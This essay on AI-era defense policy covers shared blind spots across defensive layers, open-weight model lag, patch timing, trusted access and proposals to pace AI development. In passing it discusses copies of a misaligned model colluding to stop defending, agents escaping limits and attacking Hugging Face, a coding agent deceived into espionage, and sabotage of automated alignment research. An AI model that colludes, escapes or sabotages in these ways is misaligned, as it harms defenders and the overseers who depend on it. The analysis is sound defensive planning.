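Engineers have long dealt with this problem in power plants and aircraft. Suppose an attack has to get through four layers of defense, and each layer fails 10 percent of the time. If the failures are independent, all four fail together with probability

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001

or once in 10,000 attacks. Now suppose a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause that defeats every layer at once, such as a flaw in a component they all use. That cause strikes in 1 percent of attacks. In the rest, the layers can still fail separately, each with a chance of about 9 percent, so the total is roughly

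0.01 + 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09 ≈ 0.0101

The defense now fails about once in 100 attacks, a hundred times as often as before, although each layer is just as reliable. Nearly all of the risk comes from the shared cause. Adding four more layers with the same flaw would leave the failure rate at 1 percent, whereas eight independent layers would all fail together once in 100 million attacks.

AI makes defensive layers more likely to fail for the same reason, because few companies can build the best models. If one model runs all the layers, anything it consistently fails to recognize can get past all of them. The next table shows the effect of spreading four layers across several models, assuming that different models share no failures.

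| Who runs the four layers | Chance that all four fail | About once in |
|---|---|---|
| One model runs all four | 1% | 100 attacks |
| One model runs three, another runs one | 0.11% | 930 attacks |
| Two models run two each | 0.03% | 3,000 attacks |
| Four different models | 0.01% | 10,000 attacks |

Moving a single layer to a different model makes the defense about nine times less likely to fail. Even a worse model can help. If the fourth layer runs on an older system that fails 30 percent of the time, independently of the other layers, all four fail about once in 310 attacks. That is a third of the failure rate from using the best model for every layer.

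A hospital choosing its own software may well make the opposite choice, since the best model gives it the strongest single layer of defense. If 1,000 hospitals all reason this way, one shared flaw can defeat them all in the same week, when none can send patients or staff to another. Each hospital's choice makes the others' failures more likely to coincide with its own, but it bears only part of the resulting harm. A program that supports many defenders can account for this, for example by subsidizing the second-best model for some of them.

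Defenders already depend on the same few systems. Project Glasswing's members share Anthropic's models, and the partners in Rosalind Biodefense share GPT-Rosalind, whether they work on screening, detection or vaccines. If GPT-Rosalind failed to recognize a new kind of engineered virus, the screeners might approve an order to synthesize it and the vaccine designers might choose the wrong target. Detection is less exposed because metagenomic sequencing doesn't depend on recognizing the pathogen.

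A thousand defenders who are decentralized in Buterin's sense, each owning their equipment and answering to no central authority, still share a flaw if they all download the same open model.

Buying from different companies is also not enough to make the layers independent. The commenter who analyzed Critch's immune system as a security problem noted that some attacks on computer memory fail against three computers that compare results and vote, since the attack would have to cause the same error in all of them at once. Voting protects against random faults but not against a mistake in the program that all three run. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket was lost about 40 seconds after launch because its main and backup navigation units ran the same software and shut down for the same reason, a fraction of a second apart.

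Separately written programs share mistakes too. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same program and ran each version on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different people found the same parts of the problem difficult. Language models seem to share mistakes in a similar way. In 2025 Elliot Kim, Nikhil Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them, and on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them. AI models alone therefore can't reach the bottom row of the table, and the differences between them may be shrinking as they improve.

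Adding a different method of defense is more valuable than adding a different brand of AI. Air filters, machine-checked proofs, firewalls that allow only listed connections and observant nurses don't share a language model's blind spots. A director could require every important defense to include at least one layer that works without AI, even if that layer is the weakest.

Deliberate sabotage is worse than a shared blind spot. Copies of one misaligned model could recognize each other and stop defending at the same moment, and the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face showed how quickly copies can start cooperating. Testing each copy separately wouldn't reveal this. Sabotage is just as serious a concern for a single system that carries out a decisive act, because by design it would have no other layer of defense behind it.

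### Evidence that would favor each route

Sudden jumps in ability would support Yudkowsky's view, since defenders can't prepare for attacks that no earlier system could attempt. On AISI's hardened network, GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, which is some evidence of such a jump. But this was one exercise, and smooth improvement can look like a jump when a test counts only complete success. Tests that record how far each model gets would show whether progress was gradual.

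The number of actors a director has to plan for depends on how long a new ability takes to spread. If it spreads slowly, a careful leader can give defenders a real head start. The gap between Glasswing and Kimi K3 was only about 100 days, although Kimi K3 still lagged in building new attacks. A delay of several years would be much better for defenders than one of a few months, and it would also make a decisive act by a single actor more feasible, because that actor would face fewer rivals.

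The small disasters of 2026 support both sides. Agents escaped their limits in tests and did little lasting damage, so developers could learn from the failures, as Christiano expects. But OpenAI had missed signs of the problem weeks earlier, and Yudkowsky doubts that people will use such warnings in time. The case for relying on many defensive systems would be much stronger if developers fixed the causes and later, more capable models stayed within their scope in situations they couldn't recognize as tests, and weaker if the same failures returned at each new level of ability.

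A program can now measure whether its defensive layers fail independently. It can run the same 1,000 realistic attacks against each layer separately and count the ones that get past more than one. If two layers each miss 100 attacks and their failures are independent, about 10 attacks should get past both. If 60 do, the second layer adds much less protection than its failure rate suggests. The test reveals little about sabotage, but it would catch many of the shared blind spots that are easiest to fix.

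The most important evidence for a decisive act would be a reliable way to verify the alignment of a system far more capable than its overseers. Nobody has one, and even a company that did would alarm every government by planning such an act. Proof that defenses can't work might come only when they had failed, too late to start preparing an alternative. In the meantime, states can openly prepare some emergency measures, such as the means to cut power to data centers on their own territory. Cutting power doesn't require superhuman AI, and preparing to do it threatens rivals much less than a company's plan to destroy everyone else's machines would.

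## Getting defensive tools to defenders before attackers

Many modest defenses can hold off a dangerous AI system only if they are working before attackers get equally good tools. Defenders' head start is the time between when they can use a new AI capability and when attackers have an equal one. The release of an equally capable open-weight model usually ends this head start, because attackers can remove its safeguards and run it where no company can monitor them. Until then, attackers have to misuse a closed model, and its developer can monitor their use and cut off their access.

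In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its coding agent to try to spy on about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group deceived the agent into treating the work as defensive security testing, and the agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Attackers this resourceful may hardly have to wait for frontier capabilities. Others wait longer than the release dates of open-weight models suggest, because the largest models need expensive servers. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year (*Open-weight models*).

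### How far behind open-weight models are

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the first closed model that reached an open-weight model's score. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months, using an index of general ability. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* looked only at cyberattack skills. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months before it. In a long simulated attack, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, also matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to a closed model about four months older.

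In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the cyber ability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. On December 3, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) compared general ability and put the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind and the leading American open model, Amazon Ergo, about six months behind.

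These figures don't form a clean trend, and the lag depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared. AISI's July result also came before open developers had matched the large jump in cyber ability that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. AISI warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether they would. The longer lag in October may mean the jump was harder to copy.

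Benchmarks can understate or overstate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models*, a forum analysis, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones, though some private testers used outside hosts that may have run the open models badly. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating security incidents and discovering flaws.

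The lag also depends on the task. The testing company Vals tested how well models could break into simulated corporate networks. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a restricted OpenAI model completed about 81 percent of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73 percent. The gap was wider in the harder exercise, which required getting from one company's network into another's. The OpenAI model reached 27 of 31 objectives in that exercise, and the DeepSeek model reached 21.

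A director planning against ordinary break-ins should therefore assume a lag of about four months, and perhaps six or seven for complicated ones. GPT-6 Astra, which got through AISI's hardened network in every run it completed, came out on September 3, 2026. If these lags hold, attackers could download a model with similar abilities between early January and early April 2027. Astra's median successful run cost $429, according to Help Net Security, so the price would deter few criminals.

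### The head-start calculation

Once an organization has installed the repair for a flaw, the time it has to spare is

lag − time to find and fix − time to install

If the lag is four months, finding and fixing a flaw takes one month, and a typical organization takes two months to install the repair, one month is left over. An organization that takes eight months to install it finishes in month nine, so it is exposed for five months. The table repeats the calculation for other lags, still allowing one month to find and fix the flaw.

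| Lag | Installs in two weeks | Installs in two months | Installs in eight months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.5 months to spare | Nothing to spare | Exposed for 6 months |
| 4 months | 2.5 months to spare | 1 month to spare | Exposed for 5 months |
| 7 months | 5.5 months to spare | 4 months to spare | Exposed for 2 months |

Even the longest lag doesn't protect the slowest organizations, which are mostly trailing-edge, and neither does faster discovery. If AI cut finding and fixing a flaw from a month to a week, an organization that takes eight months to install the repair would gain about three weeks. If it installed the repair in three months instead of eight, a four-month lag would be just long enough to protect it.

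The calculation is too optimistic when attackers can read a fix before users receive it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such Firefox fixes into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who can do this needn't wait for a model that finds new flaws. If the fix in the example becomes public after one month, the two-month organization is exposed for two months and the eight-month one for eight. Developers can avoid much of this exposure by publishing a fix only when the update is ready to install and installing updates automatically.

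AI also increases the number of repairs. According to Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026), major organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos Preview. If installation time grew in proportion, it would rise from two months to seven, and the typical organization would no longer have a month to spare but would be exposed for four months. The effect is probably smaller, because one update can carry many repairs. A run of critical disclosures in October was nicknamed "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, takes reports of overworked security responders as a sign that the system is working. That is plausible for companies that employ responders, but a small utility may have none.

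### Trusted access, Daybreak and the OpenAI Foundation

Trusted access extends the head start by letting defenders begin before the public does. Suppose a developer gives vetted defenders a model two months before its general release, and an equally capable open-weight model follows four months after that release. The vetted defenders have six months before the open-weight model arrives, so one that installs repairs in two months has four to spare. Customers of vetted software vendors can benefit too, since a vendor that starts earlier can ship repairs earlier.

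Some evidence suggests that early access speeds up the discovery of flaws. A post reproduced by Mediafax summarizes a paper on 13 large American firms that got Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. They disclosed about 120 percent more flaws than 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic had barred. The American firms' own security teams went from about four finds a month to 32. The gain was only about 40 percent against 26 large firms outside China, which make a better comparison. Anthropic also chose the participants, and the paper counts only disclosed flaws, so it doesn't measure how many customers installed the repairs.

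OpenAI runs a trusted access program for cybersecurity called Daybreak. By November its security model, GPT-6 Cyber, was available to selected customers and in use at Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which already have strong security teams. In September OpenAI added Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, a branch for weaker defenders. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes the commitment as $1 billion in subsidized access to OpenAI's security tools, training and technical support. The branch starts with American water utilities, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits, and OpenAI planned to extend it to partner countries within weeks.

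Training and technical support help organizations install repairs, the step where the slowest ones lose most of their time. But the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, so dividing $1 billion among them alone would give each one $20,000 and leave nothing for the banks or the grid. That could pay for a good one-time cleanup but not a technician's annual salary. The money would go further if OpenAI concentrated on the few vendors whose equipment thousands of utilities share. The useful measure of success would be the change in how many days participating utilities take to install a critical repair after they join.

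The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about 26 percent of OpenAI, has more money and a broader purpose. Observer valued the stake at around $130 billion and reports that the foundation has pledged a combined $25 billion to health and AI resilience. It planned to spend at least $1 billion across all its areas in 2026, up from about $7.6 million in 2024. OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba leads the resilience work, which covers safer models, protection for young users, and preparation for natural and AI-enabled biological threats. The foundation announced in September that Paul Christiano, whose case for many modest defenses appeared earlier, had joined its board. Unlike subsidized model access, the foundation's money can pay for air-filter trials and maintainers' salaries, but the pledge doesn't guarantee that it will, since safer chatbots for teenagers also count as resilience.

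### Four ways to speed up a chosen tool

Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes four ways to make a particular AI application arrive sooner. The examples here apply them to defense.

- Improve the data. Developers need examples of good work and a reliable way to grade it. Patches that pass every test but fail human review would make a valuable collection.
- Build scaffolding, the software around a model that gives it tools and breaks its work into steps. It can be worthwhile even if a better model soon makes it obsolete.
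- Influence who gets computing power. As AI does more of the research, these decisions will increasingly determine which fields advance, so a developer could reserve a share for defensive work.
- Remove barriers that have nothing to do with AI. A hospital that has already agreed on the contract, privacy terms and testing procedure can start using a tool on the day it comes out.

Forethought claims that even small speed-ups can change which capability comes first. Suppose open-weight models will be able to write a new kind of attack in June, and defensive AI will be able to rewrite the vulnerable code reliably in August. Speeding up the defensive tool by three months would make it available in May, before the attack. If the tool had been due a year later, the same speed-up would shorten the period of danger but not prevent it. The claim is strongest when the two capabilities would arrive at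 nearly the same time, which is hard to know in advance.

Forethought expects that some applications, especially the obviously profitable ones, can be sped up by only weeks or months, while neglected ones might be sped up by years. That favors tools for small utilities over tools for banks. The first two methods can also help attackers, because anyone can use a good grading scheme for finding flaws to train their own model. Removing barriers to adoption helps defenders almost exclusively and shortens installation, so it looks like the best place for a cyber program to start.

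### Who is left out

Defenders can lose access for reasons unrelated to them. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign person use its Mythos and Fable models, reportedly because someone had found a way around the safeguards. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everybody. The department exempted certain trusted partners two weeks later, and Fable became available abroad again on July 1. A European hospital that relied on Fable would have lost 19 days, about a sixth of a four-month head start.

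Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation. Europe built Galileo because the United States, though an ally, might deny others its GPS signal. For AI, they recommend negotiated guarantees of access, pooled regional capability, and open-weight models as a hedge. Open-weight models are an imperfect hedge because the best ones are Chinese and Beijing could restrict future ones.

Small maintainers may struggle to pass vetting. A large company has lawyers to complete an application and a reputation to support it, but a volunteer who maintains a library that thousands of companies use may have neither. Looser vetting would let in impostors, and the spies who posed as security testers show how easy it is to pretend to be a defender. A developer can reduce that risk by verifying that an applicant controls a particular project and letting the model search only that project's code.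 It makes sense to start with the most widely used libraries, where one repair protects the most people.

### Whether the sellers profit from the threat

OpenAI announced its $1 billion on the day it unveiled GPT-6 Astra, and warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread in the coming months. It was thus offering a defense against a capability it had helped to advance, while both it and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Woodward and Rogoyski suspect that some announcements of dangerous capabilities serve to attract attention and investment.

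The companies can reasonably answer that government testers have confirmed much of the danger and that other developers would eventually reach the same abilities. But open-weight models lag behind the closed developers' releases, so faster progress at the frontier probably makes them arrive sooner too. Graphistry's researchers suggested that Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 on the outputs of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Axios reports that Z.ai didn't respond, and the claim remains unproven. If it is true, leading models are directly helping to build the ones that attackers will download.

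A subsidy that defenders can spend only on the donor's product also wins the donor future customers and makes more defenders depend on one model. A program director can avoid both problems by insisting on money that defenders can spend on staff, open models or a competitor's product. The OpenAI Foundation could offer such money, though its wealth still rises with OpenAI's value.

### Whether restriction conflicts with decentralization

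Trusted access conflicts with Buterin's condition of decentralization, which open-weight models fit much better. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own computers without sending out patient data. Nobody can withdraw the model once it is released, which also means criminals can keep using it.

Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack by OpenAI's agents. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, of the AI safety organization SaferAI, calls this overstated and opposes open release of dangerous capabilities. He points out that a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. This is a good objection to relying on open models to protect hospitals, but it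 also applies to closed models, because a hospital that adapts slowly gets little from either.

In the Vals test, an attempt with DeepSeek's open model cost about $2 to $3, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's restricted model. According to The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей*, limits on access may work less well than developers had hoped. Many defensive jobs, such as keeping an inventory of machines or scheduling updates, don't need the newest model, so a small organization could do them with an open one.

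The case for restricting a capability is strongest early in the head start and weakens as open models catch up. When a developer restricts a capability, it could therefore set a review date, perhaps four months away, and widen access then unless independent tests show that open models are still well behind. It could also publish its access criteria and let rejected applicants appeal to someone outside the company. The company would still control access for a few months, which Buterin might find uncomfortable, but that control would not become permanent by default.

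### Whether defensive tools speed up AI in general

Building defensive tools faster might also bring forward the dangerous systems they are meant to guard against. Forethought thinks this effect is very small for applications far from AI research, such as negotiation tools. Such tools may shorten the time to transformative AI by attracting investment, or lengthen it by drawing talented people away from other AI work. The effect could be larger for applications that automate research, because progress in one field can spill over into another. For these, Forethought would weigh the benefit of having the tool sooner against the preparation the world could have done in the lost time.

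Many cyber tools fall on the riskier side. Software that helps a water utility install updates adds almost nothing to AI research, but an agent that can rewrite and test large programs is useful to every AI laboratory. Suppose such an agent gives software defenders an extra three months and brings all later AI capabilities forward by one month. Software defenders gain time overall, but biological defenders lose a month because vaccine trials and safety studies of germicidal lamps take as long as before.

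## Deciding how far to rely on defense and how far on slowing AI

If building defensive tools can also bring dangerous AI forward, a program director has to decide how much to rely on defense and how much on slowing AI down. In *d/acc*, Buterin describes the objection to his first essay that he found strongest. People in AI safety agreed that defenses could work given fifty years to build them, but they thought AGI was about three years away and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) another three years after that. On that schedule, speeding up defense isn't enough, and somebody also has to slow dangerous AI.

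Buterin wrote this in January 2025, so on his critics' timetable AGI would arrive around the start of 2028. A one-year trial of germicidal lamps starting in early 2027 would end about then, before most buildings had them. Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered little beyond vague appeals not to build risky forms of superintelligence, and he gave two answers that were more specific.

### Buterin's two stopgaps

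His milder answer is liability, which makes whoever causes damage pay for it. He would start with users, because they decide what the AI does. Holding them liable would also give developers a reason to build tools that reliably follow users' intentions. Some users are too poor to pay or too anonymous to be held liable, so he would also accept liability for developers and for companies that offer AI as a service.

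He also suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI hacks it and uses it to cause a catastrophe. Companies often leave their customers to bear the cost of a breach, and liability would give a water utility, for example, a strong reason to install repairs. But a small utility couldn't pay for a catastrophe, so the rule would probably need compulsory insurance, with lower premiums for utilities that install repairs quickly.

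Liability works worst for the largest harms. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. Society's expected loss is $100 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is $1 billion and its incentive to be careful is a hundredth of what it should be. Buterin also thinks militaries are the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster, and lawsuits have little effect on them.

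If liability proved too weak, he would want the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He thinks a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. To make this possible, industrial AI chips would need weekly permission from three international bodies to operate. Each permission would cover every such chip or none, so a government couldn't exempt its own army. Consumer computers would keep running.

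This design would also stop many defensive AI systems. A hospital AI that runs in a distant data center would shut down along with the dangerous systems. Air filters, installed patches and small models on the hospital's own computers would keep working, so people running a defense program should build those first if they expect a pause.

Buterin calls both measures temporary stopgaps because a laptop can eventually do what a supercomputer does now. Better algorithms make this happen sooner. Joe Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a project with 10 percent of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with 1 percent in about four and a half.

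By the same estimate, algorithms would be eight times as efficient two years into Buterin's pause, so a world with 10 percent of its computing power could do about 80 percent of what it could do before the pause. With 1 percent, it could do only 8 percent. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers need computing power for experiments. Still, a 99 percent cut would give the world much more time than a 90 percent cut, which might be nearly useless by the end of its second year.

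### Three uses for early AI labor

Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, treats defense as one part of a larger effort. In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith argues for using as much AI labor as possible to strengthen three things:

- Safety progress is the ability to build more capable AI safely. AI can help by testing ways to train models to behave well.
- Risk evaluation is the ability to tell how dangerous the next step would be. AI can help by looking for bad behavior in new models.
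- Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when the next step isn't safe. AI can help by checking whether others are keeping an agreement to slow down.

Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. Explorers need a lamp that melts the slime, a flashlight to see it, and the discipline to stand still until the way is clear. The lamp stands for safety progress, and defense belongs mostly there because Carlsmith counts hardening the world as safety progress. For example, an AI that escapes control can do less harm if other people's computers are hard to break into.

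The plan depends on a period when AI can do useful safety work but can't yet overpower people. Suppose AI becomes useful at 100 points of ability and can overpower everyone at 130. If it gains 30 points a year, the period lasts one year. Hardening that raises the second threshold to 145 extends it to 18 months, and halving the pace of AI progress extends it to two years. Doing both extends it to three years, a gain of 24 months, while the separate gains add up to 18. On these assumptions, defense is more valuable when somebody is also slowing AI, so a director shouldn't treat the two as rivals for the same budget.

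The period when AI can do alignment research but can't yet sabotage it could be very short, or might not exist at all. Nobody can be sure when it has ended, so risk evaluation needs its own share of the work.

### The case for alignment research first

Some people would use the first transformative systems for alignment research before defense. If AI could reliably align its successors, developers could trust those successors with jobs that require a high degree of alignment, including many defensive ones. The best evidence so far for this view comes from an August 2026 experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten known kinds of bad behavior in other models, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests.

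Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator for scoring. It repeated this cycle for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test questions, and a monitor rejected methods that copied answers from stronger models. For all ten behaviors, the best method also improved results on a test that the agents had not optimized for, and it still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

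Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each and covered seven of the ten behaviors. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20 percent. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, at about $4 an hour per agent, not counting the computing power used to train the models. One human researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

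As Chen and colleagues point out, the comparison is biased in the agents' favor, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The main experiments also used small models, although later runs reduced all ten behaviors together in two much larger models.

A system that behaves well only when someone is watching might get a perfect score on every test. Chen and colleagues chose behaviors that public tests can already measure, which makes automation safer because a wrong answer gets a low score. Where people have to judge the results, an automated researcher's mistakes or sabotage could go unnoticed. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* adds practical obstacles, such as shortages of data, time, money or staff, and concludes that restraint remains extremely important.

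A strong reply in favor of defense is that alignment research protects people only from the AI systems it aligns. A perfectly obedient model is dangerous when a criminal gives it orders. Other developers may ignore a published training method, just as companies ignore published patches, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train the good behavior out of it. A hospital with stronger defenses is safer in all of these cases.

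A developer that trains very capable models should give alignment research priority on its best systems, because the developer creates the risk of misalignment and nobody else can fix its models. A government or foundation can't align other people's AI, so it has more reason to make defense its main job.

### What slowing down costs

Carlsmith thinks it is too pessimistic to describe the race to build AI as a prisoner's dilemma, as people often do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does. In his example, a country believes that the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, the country has reason to rush too. But if the rival waits, rushing raises the country's own risk of extinction from 10 percent to 50. Both countries can then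 prefer to wait as long as each believes the other will. This reasoning fails if one government doesn't believe in the danger at all.

Even under a perfect agreement to wait, engineered pandemics or nuclear war could destroy civilization in the meantime, and a safe superintelligence might have prevented them. Carlsmith puts the risk from such causes at about 0.1 percent a year. On this simple model, delay is worthwhile if each year of it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by more than 0.1 percentage points, which he thinks would be easy for at least a few years.

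That low figure might rise. Suppose AI that is already available raised the annual risk of a civilization-ending engineered pandemic to 1 percent. A pause would then have to cut misalignment risk by more than one percentage point a year to be worthwhile. If better detection and cleaner air halved the pandemic risk, the pause would need to cut misalignment risk by only half as much. Defense makes waiting safer, so people who mainly want to slow AI have a reason to support it.

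Carlsmith worries more about how governments would enforce restraint. An international body that decides when AI development may continue would need to see each country's most secret methods, and its staff might leak them to rivals. One government could also end up with the power to stop everyone else. Forethought suggests that AI inspectors could reduce the risk of leaks by checking compliance without revealing what they saw. If this worked, building them would be a defensive project that directly makes restraint possible.

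### The 2026 debate on pacing AI

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers, who included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted the option to buy time and didn't call for an immediate halt. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

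Proposals became more specific in November, when Pachocki suggested that companies agree not to push their models past a set score for predicting text until they can monitor the models well enough. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), he did not say what the first limit should be and conceded that some techniques improve a model without changing its score. Agreements between competitors can also break antitrust law, and *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) addresses that risk.

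On November 30, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for American law. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) summarizes them:

1. Companies assess risks before training a new frontier model, before using it internally and before releasing it, and they publish serious incidents.
2. A government agency or a licensed third party tests and audits the models, and the authorities can block dangerous ones.
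3. Independent evaluators work inside the companies with nearly the same access as employees.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the regulator can extend the wait.
5. Safety standards rise with a model's abilities, and the authorities can stop training or use if a company doesn't meet them.

Amodei would also keep civil liability, so a careless company would have to pay for damage even if it had followed every rule. This is close to Buterin's first answer. Buterin rejects a full halt as impractical and undesirable.

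Anthropic also moved the start of large-scale training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. It is trying out a 14-day wait before a new model can help make its successor more capable. During the wait, the model can work on security and safety if Anthropic considers it safe to use internally. This makes differential technological development a company rule, since protective work gets the new model first. However, 14 days is far less than the months defenders need. At the rate maintainers have been patching the open-source flaws Anthropic has reported, even six weeks would clear only about 3 percent of the backlog.

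The delay is also only partial. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues at Anthropic, and that hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Critics of Amodei's proposals said tighter rules could protect established companies from competition, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*.

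The most common objection to an American slowdown is that China would take the lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Holding back finished models for longer would probably preserve the lead, because Chinese developers would have less to copy.

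Delaying the release of models would also help defenders, as long as vetted defenders could use them in the meantime. With a four-month lag before open-weight models catch up, an organization that takes eight months to install a repair is exposed for five months. If developers delayed each release by six more months and the lag stayed the same, that organization would finish a month before open-weight models caught up. This assumes that nobody steals the model or matches it independently.

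By early December 2026, many people who build advanced AI had accepted that defense needs to come with some restraint. But the slowing had been mostly voluntary and brief. A director should plan defenses on the assumption that AI development won't slow down, and should help build ways to slow it before anyone needs them.

### Three indicators and when to change course

Three measurements could show whether defense is keeping up. Each should come from somebody outside the program.

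| Indicator | How to measure it | Keep the emphasis on defense | Shift effort to restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from flaw to installed patch | Time until nine in ten critical machines have the repair | At least a month less than the open-weight lag | Longer than the lag for two quarters in a row |
| Time to detect an outbreak | Time until officials get an alert about an unknown pathogen | Under 20 days | Over 30 days |
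| Critical systems that pass an attack exercise | Share of randomly chosen systems that hold out for a week against the best AI model | Above 90 percent | Below 50 percent, or a fall of 10 points with a new model |

The thresholds are rough judgments, and readings between them call for work on both defense and slowing AI. The first compares defenders' speed with the time attackers need to get an equally capable model, now around four months. The second assumes that an outbreak starts with ten people, that cases double every three days and that health workers can trace about 1,000 cases. The outbreak passes 1,000 cases after 20 days and 10,000 after 30. If clean air and masks slowed the doubling to six days, officials would have 40 days instead of 20 before cases passed 1,000. Evaluators can test the detection system by secretly adding a harmless genetic sequence to sewage samples, though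 this doesn't show how long a real virus takes to become common enough to detect.

The attack exercise needs a large sample. If 40 of 50 systems pass, the true share could be from about 67 to 89 percent, so a ten-point fall might be due to chance. With 200 systems, the uncertainty is about six points either way.

If any one measurement shows defense falling behind, that should be enough to shift effort toward slowing AI, because attackers can choose the weakest route and good software patching doesn't stop a biological virus. Nobody publishes these measurements, but patching speed may already favor slowing AI, because the result depends on the slowest tenth of critical machines.

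To shift toward slowing AI, a director could stop funding tools that are also useful for AI research, such as agents that rewrite large programs, while still paying people to install repairs. Some staff could move to developing ways to verify agreements. If Amodei's fourth principle became law, the program could send its readings to the regulator as grounds for extending the wait. Carlsmith warns against demanding near-proof of safety before a pause ends, since waiting has its own risks, so the director should also say in advance which readings would end the restraint.

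None of the three indicators would detect a developer losing control of its own AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measurements that address this, such as how often AI systems subvert their instructions and how often their errors escape human review. It stresses that no single measurement is enough. A program could contractually require its AI supplier to report these figures.

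### False confidence, and defense as an excuse

Reassuring results can be wrong. In its July review of test runs for break-ins, Anthropic used AI agents to find the runs in which Claude might have had internet access. The search seemed thorough, but it missed a set of runs that contained the fourth break-in, from January. Anthropic didn't find them until August, while gathering records that METR, an outside evaluation group, wanted.

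Letting utilities choose whether to be tested can mislead in the same way. Suppose half of a country's utilities volunteer for an attack exercise and 90 percent of them pass, while only 30 percent of the others would. The measured pass rate would be 90 percent, but the rate across all utilities would be 60 percent. Evaluators should therefore choose which utilities to test.

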